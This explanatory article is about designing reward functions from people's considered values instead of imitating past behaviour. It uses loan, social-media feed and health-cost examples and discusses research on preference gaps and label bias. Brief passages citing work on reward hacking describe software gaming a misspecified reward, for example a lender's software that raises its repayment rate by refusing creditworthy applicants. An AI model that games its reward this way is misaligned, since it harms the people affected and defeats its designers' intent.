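# Specifying rewards from people's considered values rather than their past behaviour

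## What a reward function is and why it can depart from past behaviour

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives these numbers and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Whoever writes the rule therefore decides what counts as good or bad. In much other machine learning, engineers train a program to imitate a record of what people did. The two approaches can produce very different systems, because people often haven't acted as they think, on reflection, they should have. Designers who write a reward function can ask people for these considered opinions and build them into the rule, even where they contradict the record.

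### A lender with a file of old decisions

Suppose a lender wants software to decide loan applications and has ten years of decisions by its loan officers on file. Among the applicants were 100 people with sound finances who had once taken a career break. The officers approved 30 of them and refused 70. Suppose also that 90 of the 100 would have repaid. (The figures are fictional, and a real lender would not know the last one so neatly.)

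The software needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here a situation is an application, and the actions are to approve or refuse it. A policy may involve chance. For example, the officers roughly followed the policy "approve such people 30 per cent of the time", though nobody wrote it down.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human decisions. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions, under the assumption that the expert acted optimally. Training reduces some measure of the gap between the program's choices and the recorded ones. With the usual measure, cross-entropy, and with $p$ for the program's probability of approving someone from this group, the quantity to minimise is

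$$L(p) = -0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.3$. More data or a bigger network only brings the program closer to 0.3. Nothing in the formula depends on whether anyone repaid.

Suppose the lender instead writes a reward function that gives +1 for a loan that the borrower repays, −5 for a default and 0 for a refusal. Approving someone from the group earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$ on average, so a policy that approves with probability $p$ earns $0.4p$ per applicant. The officers' policy earns 0.12. Approving everyone in the group, which no officer ever did, earns 0.4.

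An objective is the quantity that training increases or reduces. In reinforcement learning, it is the expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call this total the value of a policy and point out that any reward function therefore ranks all policies. The policy behind someone's past behaviour may rank low. Imitation provides no such ranking, because its target is the frequency of past actions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a learner can sometimes match the reward a demonstrator achieved without matching the demonstrator's actions.

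A reward function also covers events that don't appear in any record of past behaviour. People care about many things they have never had to act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not having a scorpion in one's bedroom. Similarly, a lender may feel strongly that nobody should lose a loan to a typing error, even if the lender has no such case on file.

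### How far copying can go

A program that copies people provably cannot outperform the best of them, at least in an idealised setting. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a program that learns from unlimited data produced by several experts, each equally likely to have made any given decision. The policy that minimises cross-entropy is then the average of the experts' policies. Because expected reward is linear in the policy, the program's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed that of the best expert.

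A program that imitates people can sometimes outperform them, but the way it does so works against the lender. Instead of letting the program draw its actions at the frequencies it learned, engineers can make it favour its most probable action. This setting, called low temperature, amounts to a majority vote among the experts it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained chess programs on games from the website Lichess and capped the rating of the players in the data. At a temperature close to zero, the programs that learned from players rated at most 1000 and at most 1300 both played at about 1500. Weak players blunder in different places, so the vote cancels many of the blunders. The program that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of diversity in the data.

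In the loan file, the majority decision on career breaks is refusal, so using the same low temperature raises the refusal rate from 70 to 100 per cent, and earnings per applicant fall from 0.12 to zero. Voting helps with mistakes that vary from officer to officer, but it strengthens a bias that most officers share. A distortion that passes from past human decisions into a system that learns from them is called an inherited bias. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that imperfect experts put bias or errors into the data, which the learner may replicate, and it mentions methods that adjust how much influence the expert has. These methods need information about which demonstrations are bad, and raw frequencies do not provide it.

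### Learning a reward from people

The lender wrote its reward by hand. For many tasks, such as scoring how tactful a reply is, nobody can do this well, so researchers have looked for ways to learn the reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In the driving example of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), behavioural cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the features of the expert's routes that would explain the turn. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the inferred reward. In new situations, this partly avoids copying past behaviour. But a reward that subtracts points for a career break would explain the loan officers' decisions well, and behaviour alone cannot rule it out, since many different rewards fit the same choices.

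Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that standard methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, which ties the result to the demonstrator's own performance. To avoid this, they add a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best and train a neural network to learn a reward whose total is higher for the better ones. The ranking rules out rewards that would otherwise fit the demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record, but a single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations eliminates it because it gives both the same total. On simulated robots and Atari video games, policies trained this way often scored more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

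The ranking carried information that the behaviour lacked. In the robot experiments this information was unusually good because it came from the simulator's true reward, although the method tolerated a fair amount of noise in other tests. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves sufficient conditions for a policy trained on a learned reward to beat the demonstrator. Roughly, the conditions are that the demonstrator leaves enough room for improvement, the learned reward has a small enough error, and the trained policy ends up in nearly the same situations as the best possible one.

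A reward model applies this idea to human judgements. It is a learned model that predicts how people would rate or rank an output, and its prediction serves as the reward in training. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known case, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. People make pairwise comparisons: they look at two outputs and say which is better. The model gives each output a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

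$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

fits the choices people made. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a judge prefers the higher output, and a gap of 2 to 88 per cent. Only gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Lambert observes that training on such a reward conveys what a better response looks like, where imitation supplies one specific response to reproduce. He also calls the reward at best a proxy for what people want.

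### One borrower, three kinds of evidence

This leaves open what people should judge, and by which of their standards. Suppose a borrower who needs £6,000 uses her lender's app. Over a month, she taps four times on a banner offering £10,000 the same day. When asked on the spot what she wants from a loan, she says a low monthly payment. The lender then shows her two plans at 10 per cent a year. She would pay about £127 a month and about £1,650 in total interest over five years, or about £277 a month and about £645 in total interest over two. After thinking about it for a week, she says that she can manage the £277, wants the debt gone in two years and would like the banner removed.

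Her taps are evidence of a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person chose or did. Her quick reply is a stated preference, which she reports in answer to a question. Her reply a week later comes closer to a considered value, which a person still endorses after having relevant information, time and a chance to examine conflicts among her own judgements. Each would produce a different reward function. Rewarding taps would favour the banner, rewarding low payments would favour the five-year plan, and rewarding what she said a week later would favour the two-year plan. Commercial systems have relied heavily on revealed preferences, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that a click may neither benefit the person who makes it nor reflect her values.

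The distinction comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical paper from the AI company DeepMind that separates six things a system could try to follow. In the borrower's case, they are as follows.

| Target | What the system does | In the borrower's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do, taken literally | Finds the lowest monthly payment, even on a thirty-year loan |
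| Expressed intentions | What she means by the instruction | Finds a low payment at a sensible total cost |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Shows her the £10,000 offer |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Offers the two-year plan, if the facts would lead her to it |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Perhaps advises against borrowing |
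| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Also weighs fairness to other applicants |

Gabriel finds problems with nearly every target. Following instructions literally can lead to results like King Midas's, whose food turned to gold. Revealed preferences include preferences for things that harm the chooser and malicious wishes about other people. They also adapt to hardship, so someone with few opportunities may come to want little. Better information corrects preferences based on ignorance, but a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt someone. Gabriel favours an approach based on principles that combines several of the targets, and he insists that no amount of data about what people do can by itself settle what a system ought to do.

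Considered values do not fit exactly into any one row. They resemble informed preferences, but an informed preference is hypothetical (what a person *would* want), while a considered value is one she has actually endorsed after thinking. Designers can therefore collect considered values through elicitation, which is any structured way of asking people for their preferences or values. Philosophers call the ideal end of that thinking reflective equilibrium, where a person's general principles and her judgements about cases agree.

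### Two reasons for doubt

Stated answers may be no better than behaviour. A loan officer who distrusts career breaks when he assesses applications may say so on a questionnaire too, or he may give whatever answer sounds respectable and keep assessing applications as before. Psychologists have long documented a gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews reasons not to trust either automatically. Circumstances constrain what people do, and people who are unsure what they want choose erratically. Li cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference could not accommodate. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

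Pairwise comparisons raise the same worry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the score in the Bradley–Terry model represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator happens to be using. If the officer compares two applications and a career break turns him against one of them, the reward model learns to mark down career breaks. Reinforcement learning may then produce a model that applies this penalty more consistently than he did.

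The other doubt is that a new objective may preserve the old bias even when everyone involved is sincere. Suppose the lender drops imitation and rewards the software for approving applicants whom senior officers rated as creditworthy. The label, meaning the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, is still an old human judgement, so the software learns the same prejudice from it.

Leaving something out of a reward can do similar damage. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the stated reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. Their true values are 1 and 2, so the stated reward ranks them in the wrong order. A lender makes a comparable omission if it rewards its software for a high repayment rate among approved applicants.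 The software can raise that rate by refusing anyone with the slightest irregularity, and its reward doesn't fall when it refuses applicants who would have repaid.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a discouraging general result. If policies may involve chance and nothing restricts which ones are available, then for any two nontrivial reward functions that do not rank all policies identically, some change of policy raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. The theorem guarantees only that such a change exists. How often training finds it and how much harm follows are empirical questions, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative.

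Designers who want to address both doubts first find where people's behaviour departs from their values. They then choose the outcome to optimise, decide whom and what to ask, measure the trade-offs people accept, and help them reflect. They settle disagreement through deliberation and aggregation (a rule for combining different people's answers into one objective). Next, they write the reward and train the model on it. Training penalises the model for straying from a reference policy, which is the model before reward training, so designers keep that policy from bringing back the old behaviour. Finally, they test the system and revise the objective where it fails.

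## Finding where behaviour differs from what people want

Before choosing an objective, a designer needs to know where people's behaviour departs from their values. Records of behaviour cannot show this without an assumption about how people go wrong or other evidence, such as survey answers. Much of the research comparing behaviour with survey answers concerns social media, because platforms rank posts by what users do and researchers can ask the same users which posts they wanted to see.

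### One record, opposite values

Whenever the £10,000 banner appears, the borrower can tap it or scroll past, and she keeps tapping. Perhaps tapping has a reward of 1 for her, scrolling past has a reward of 0, and she picks the action with the higher reward. Or perhaps tapping has a reward of −1, scrolling past has a reward of 0, and she reliably picks the action with the lower reward. Both explanations predict every tap, but the lender will show her more banners if it believes she is rational and remove them if it believes she is perfectly anti-rational.

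Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this always happens. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Now define a negated planner, $-p$, which does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

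$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If a planner and a reward function together explain someone's behaviour, flipping the signs of both explains it equally well. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, the borrower might tap purely out of habit, whatever the rewards are.

More data would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Guessing wrong can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a system must choose one of two actions without knowing which is worth 1 and which is worth −1. The wrong choice loses 2 compared with the right one, and tossing a coin still loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to extend this to any number of situations. It shows that whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the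 worst possible loss.

The obvious reply is that a perfectly anti-rational borrower is absurd and that the lender should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Flipping two signs adds almost nothing to a program, so $R$ and $-R$ come out about equally simple. The simplest explanations of all include one in which the borrower is fully rational and wants exactly what she does, and one in which she wants nothing. A realistic account of her mistakes would need a lot more detail. In one experiment that they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to say why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. (The claim that realistic accounts are complex is a conjecture, and the theorems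 assume a reasonable choice of programming language.)

People judge each other's mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as rational that don't come from observation. A lender makes such an assumption if it gives more weight to what a borrower says after a week's thought than to what she taps on the screen. This may well be a good assumption, but the designer has to choose it and should write it down.

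### Hurried choices in the laboratory

Many researchers assume that people make more mistakes when they choose quickly. Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking "System 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "System 2". Agan, Davenport and colleagues apply this distinction in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) to prejudice against an out-group, meaning people of another race, gender or religion. They treat deliberate choices as people's preferences, though they accept that nobody can be certain what someone truly prefers.

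In their model, a post has a value $u$ to the user. Let $g$ be 1 if the post comes from an out-group member and 0 if it comes from the user's own group, and let $b$ measure bias. The chance of a click is

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-bg)}},$$

and $b$ is larger when people choose in a hurry. For illustration, take a post with $u = 1$. From an own-group member it gets a click 73 per cent of the time. From an out-group member it gets one 71 per cent of the time if $b$ is 0.1 and 65 per cent if $b$ is 0.4. An algorithm that ranks by hurried clicks would therefore put this post below an own-group post worth only 0.7 to the user. Ranking algorithms also pool data across people, so a user with no prejudice can receive a ranking that other people's hurried clicks produced.

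To test this, Agan and colleagues asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the quality of the films could not explain any preference for some recommenders over others. They also randomly selected some participants to choose in a hurry, with five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

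Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone in their own group than one recommended by someone outside it, which they chose about 18 per cent of the time. When participants were not in a hurry, the gap was 1.4 points in the paper's text and 0.9 in its regression table, and was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Few people would say that a stranger's name should decide which film they watch. Agan and colleagues suggest that the names influenced people's choices when they had no time to think.

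They then trained one ranking algorithm on hurried choices and another on unhurried choices, and tested both on the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 positions above out-group ones, compared with about one position for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

A repeat with 753 white men supported the theory less well. The men's own choices showed no significant bias in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller under time pressure (0.5 points against 0.8). But the algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured own-group recommendations by 3.3 positions, and the one trained on unhurried choices favoured them by 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many noisy choices and so reveals a bias too small to detect in the raw data. That can happen, but an algorithm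 also turns chance patterns in its training data into consistent rankings, so this repeat is weak evidence that hurry causes bias. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a trial registration with the same title, describes plans for two larger runs of 1,600 white men each, one with a five-minute limit and the other with a one-minute limit. According to the registration, the team does not know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

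Another of their experiments suggests that biased rankings lead to more biased choices. When white men in a hurry saw films in random order, they favoured own-group recommendations by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. When they saw films in the order chosen by an algorithm trained on hurried choices, this advantage grew by 3.5 points. People tend to start at the top of a list, so the ranking put out-group recommendations at a disadvantage. If a platform then retrained its algorithm on these choices, the algorithm would be learning partly from the effects of its own ranking.

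### The audits of Facebook

Agan and colleagues then examined two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people scroll past quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends. In the researchers' survey of 300 people, users said they think somewhat harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The theory therefore predicts more bias in News Feed.

In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on a video call. For the first 60 posts in each News Feed, research assistants noted the apparent race of each person who had posted, and the user rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see that person's post. Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed placed those from people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher (standard error 0.21). This difference was about as large as the one associated with a rise of 0.7 standard deviations in the user's rating.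 Users' ratings barely differed between posts from people of their own race and posts from others.

For People You May Know, 436 of the users went through their first 60 suggestions. Agan and colleagues detected no advantage for the user's own race, and their margin of error rules out an advantage above about 0.19 positions. They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus with Muslims. News Feed placed posts from the user's own religion 1.11 positions higher. The estimate for People You May Know was about a fifth of a position, although with so few users the true figure could have been as high as 0.84.

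These results match the theory, but they don't establish that automatic behaviour caused the difference. The researchers could not see how Facebook's algorithms worked or vary their input data, and the two algorithms differ in much more than how quickly people use them. The comparison also uses a different control for each algorithm, because users rated how much they wanted to see a post but how familiar they were with a suggested friend. They may know someone without wanting that person suggested.

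Closeness between friends could also explain the News Feed result. Close friends often share a race or religion, and an algorithm might promote their posts because users interact with them often. Agan and colleagues tested part of this by excluding family members, and the advantage remained, but they did not rule out closeness among friends in general. Their American participants were young (27 on average), about two-thirds were women and about 40 per cent were Asian, although reweighting the data to match the country gave similar results. The audits are still useful to a designer because they found a gap between the ranking and what users said they wanted, even if its cause remains uncertain.

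### When more engagement means less benefit

Platforms often treat time spent as a sign that users are happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

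In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at a series of items, such as videos. An item has an average value $\bar v$ to the user's deliberate side, and spending that time elsewhere would have been worth $W$. After each item, the deliberate side wants to continue with probability $q$. Separately, each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next item even if the deliberate side wants to stop. They call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

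A session therefore has two phases. The deliberate side enjoys an average of $1/(1-q)$ items. After that the impulsive side keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which give no value and each cost $W$ in lost time. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table shows some cases with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

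| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 10/11 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Of more lasting interest | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

Session length doubles in both of the last two cases. The user's benefit also doubles in one and disappears in the other, but a platform that records only session length cannot tell the cases apart. If the content becomes any more moreish than 10/11, the user quits. The platform's records would show someone using it more and more, then suddenly deleting their account.

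Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that makes people want more may also be better. Suppose that raising $p$ also raises the average value of an item, so that $\bar v = 2 + 0.4p$. The net benefit rises from 10 to 11 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 9.2 when $p$ reaches 0.8. Engagement rises throughout, so at some point it stops being a good guide to net benefit, and the session data don't show where.

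The model is theoretical and makes simple assumptions, such as that the quality of the items does not change during a session. It also treats the deliberate side's preferences as the real ones, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Its lesson also applies outside social media. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work. The algorithm predicts diagnoses made in the moment, but its builders want the radiologist's reflective judgement. Health costs can likewise be a poor measure of illness.

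### Ranking by what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about the tweets in their own feeds to find out what session data leaves out. Twitter's algorithm predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all of them in a mixed order.

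The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. (By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets. Overall, they liked its choices very slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, time spent therefore favoured the algorithm, although participants said they preferred the recent ones.

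Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each tweet in a pool of about twenty, participants had said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and the researchers picked the ten with the most favourable answers from each person's pool. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking.

As a side effect, the feed showed readers fewer tweets from the other political side, which accounted for almost all of its drop in partisanship. It became less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and the engagement ranking in how participants felt about either side.

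This differs from the result for race and religion, where Agan and colleagues found that people's ratings barely favoured their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, giving people time to think will not remove it, and a designer who wants less hostility between parties would need a reason other than users' wishes, such as the harm hostility does to other people. Milli and colleagues also tried using hostility to opponents to break ties between tweets that a participant had rated equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce, and it's hard to say what either version would do on a real platform.

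A small study had more hopeful results. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they had not engaged with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

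The study cannot show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who had none and the final sample had only 20 participants. Their threshold for a gap was also easy to meet. Anyone who engaged with a low-quality post and gave that kind of post one coin or none counted as having a gap, but someone who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would give most of them just one.

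In interviews, the 20 participants each arranged posts for an imaginary user: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. Overall, their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did. This suggests that stated values need not produce an echo chamber, although Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen posts from across the political spectrum. Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but couldn't build one because they didn't know which sources were reliable.

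### Changing the feeds of real users

None of these audits change people's actual feeds. In a field experiment described by The Decoder, researchers changed how much hostile political content participants saw, without needing the platform's cooperation. People who saw less of it spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. Greater exposure was associated with more anger and sadness, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. A platform that judged feeds by engagement would reject the less hostile feed, even though the emotional effects favour it.

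Rankings may also change what people think. Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, reports on an experiment published in *Nature*. Switching on the algorithmic feed on X (formerly Twitter) moved users' political views to the right, and switching it off again did not move them back. The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between parties over up to three months. But if a feed can shift opinions, a survey of its long-standing users partly measures the feed's influence. A designer can reduce this problem by surveying new users before the algorithm has had much time to affect them.

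### Whether people only say what sounds good

Social media users, like the loan officer who gives a respectable answer on a questionnaire, may give answers that make them look good. Someone who prefers posts from people of their own race is unlikely to tell a researcher so. In that case, users' clicks would be better evidence of what they want than their answers, and the gap between the two would reflect their wish to look good.

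Agan and colleagues reply that their participants didn't know the Facebook study was about race. Of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose, none mentioned race or bias. They also argue that to hide a preference, a participant would have had to keep a tally of their ratings for each group over 60 posts. These arguments are fairly convincing, though people can avoid looking prejudiced without keeping count. They add that dishonest answers should also have distorted the results for People You May Know. That argument is weaker, because users there rated only how familiar someone was, so they had little to hide.

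The film experiment is better evidence because it doesn't rely on how people describe themselves. Participants chose films both with and without time pressure, and the 981 Americans showed a stronger bias when they had to hurry. Politeness cannot easily explain that difference, unless people also use the extra time to make choices that look good.

The Twitter results also count against the objection. Participants asked for fewer tweets from their opponents but wanted to keep the attacks on those opponents. They would have been unlikely to give such unflattering answers if they had wanted to seem fair-minded.

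Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by asking participants to design a feed for somebody else. This removes some of the pressure to look good, but it also changes the question, because people may recommend balanced news to a stranger without planning to read any themselves. The participants were also explaining their choices to an interviewer who had just asked them which values should guide the feed.

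The objection therefore holds for some answers, so designers have to check the ones they collect. A borrower who says she wants the banner gone might only be trying to sound sensible. Her request becomes much more credible if the lender offers her a setting that hides the banner and she uses it. Even sincere answers can change with the order of the questions.

### Estimating the gap from a small survey

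A company cannot ask every user about every item, so Agan and colleagues propose surveying a small sample of users and training a model to predict, from the features of an item and a user, how far clicks depart from stated preferences. The company can then correct its rankings for everyone else. Suppose, again with fictional figures, that 40 per cent of the lender's customers tap on the £10,000 banner but only 10 per cent of those surveyed want to see it. Only 12 per cent tap on repayment reminders, but 35 per cent of those surveyed want them. The correction would move banners down and reminders up. The company doesn't have to decide in advance which groups or products the bias affects.

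When there are no survey answers, Agan and colleagues suggest comparing a quick behaviour with a slower one. The lender could compare taps on a banner with completed applications for the loan it advertises. If one kind of banner attracts many taps but few applications, the taps are probably automatic. This comparison shows where the bias lies but not its full size, because the slower behaviour may be biased too.

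Both methods can only find a bias that weakens when people slow down. They would miss a loan officer's distrust of career breaks if he expressed it on a questionnaire too, so the lender also has to look at which applicants repaid their loans.

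## Choosing the outcome to optimise, and when that removes historical bias

Whether someone repaid a loan is a fact rather than an officer's opinion, but rewarding it still has two problems. First, the lender knows who repaid only among the applicants its officers approved, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Second, in many fields the recorded outcome depends partly on how other people treated the person. A patient's medical costs, for example, depend on how ill she is and how much care she managed to get.

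A stated objective can correct historical bias in some cases, and it works best when the recorded outcome measures what people care about equally well for every group. If past treatment has distorted the outcome, software that learns from it inherits the distortion, even if nobody trains it to copy human decisions. If the outcome is accurate but missing for everyone an official turned away, the old bias can reverse. Most of the evidence comes from software that predicts a label for each person, with an institution then acting on the highest or lowest predictions. The label serves as a reward function because it determines who counts as a good choice.

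### Ranking patients by cost

Many American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool. The study had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review also cites industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

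The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses, according to Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

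The cause was the choice of label, next year's medical costs, which the algorithm predicted accurately for both groups. Autor's lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), reproduce the figures. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score, and better predictions of cost would not have helped.

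Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in costs. Even with insurance, poorer patients may have trouble getting transport, childcare or time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in the health system. In one trial the researchers cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

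Autor uses the case to define label bias. Let $Y^*$ be what people care about, here the need for care, and let $\tilde Y$ be the recorded label on the same scale. The label can be right on average across the whole population and still satisfy

$$E[\tilde Y - Y^* \mid \text{Black}] < 0 < E[\tilde Y - Y^* \mid \text{White}].$$

In words, it understates need in one group and overstates it in the other.

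To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues swapped White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The second figure is an ideal, because the swaps relied on knowing how many chronic conditions each patient had, which a retrained algorithm would have to predict.

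### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three algorithms on two-thirds of their patients and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. Each also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. They differed most in finding expensive patients. The 3 per cent of patients ranked highest by the cost algorithm accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, compared with 12.1 per cent for the worse of the two alternatives. A health system that mainly wants to save money might care about that difference.

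The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own commercially insured patients. Autor recounts that Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to keep working together and hoped to include the improvements in a later version.

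This is a very clear demonstration that the choice of label can cause a bias and that a different choice can remove most of it. But the size of the reduction slightly overstates the improvement, because the researchers measured bias by counting chronic conditions, and the new label included a prediction of those same conditions. A count of conditions can also be biased as a label, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

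Cost was an understandable choice for the original label. The programme existed partly to reduce costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies, hospitals and academics commonly predicted costs for the same purpose. The programme's purpose determines whether it should look for the sickest patients, the most expensive ones or those whose emergencies a nurse could prevent. People had to choose among these labels, though the data could show them the consequences of each.

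### Why ordinary tests miss label bias

Engineers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the recorded label. The health algorithm looked nearly unbiased on that test. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) explains that the usual repairs can increase the bias. If engineers fit a separate model for each racial group, each model may predict that group's costs more accurately. But Black patients cost less when equally ill, so the more accurate models can give them lower scores for the same illness.

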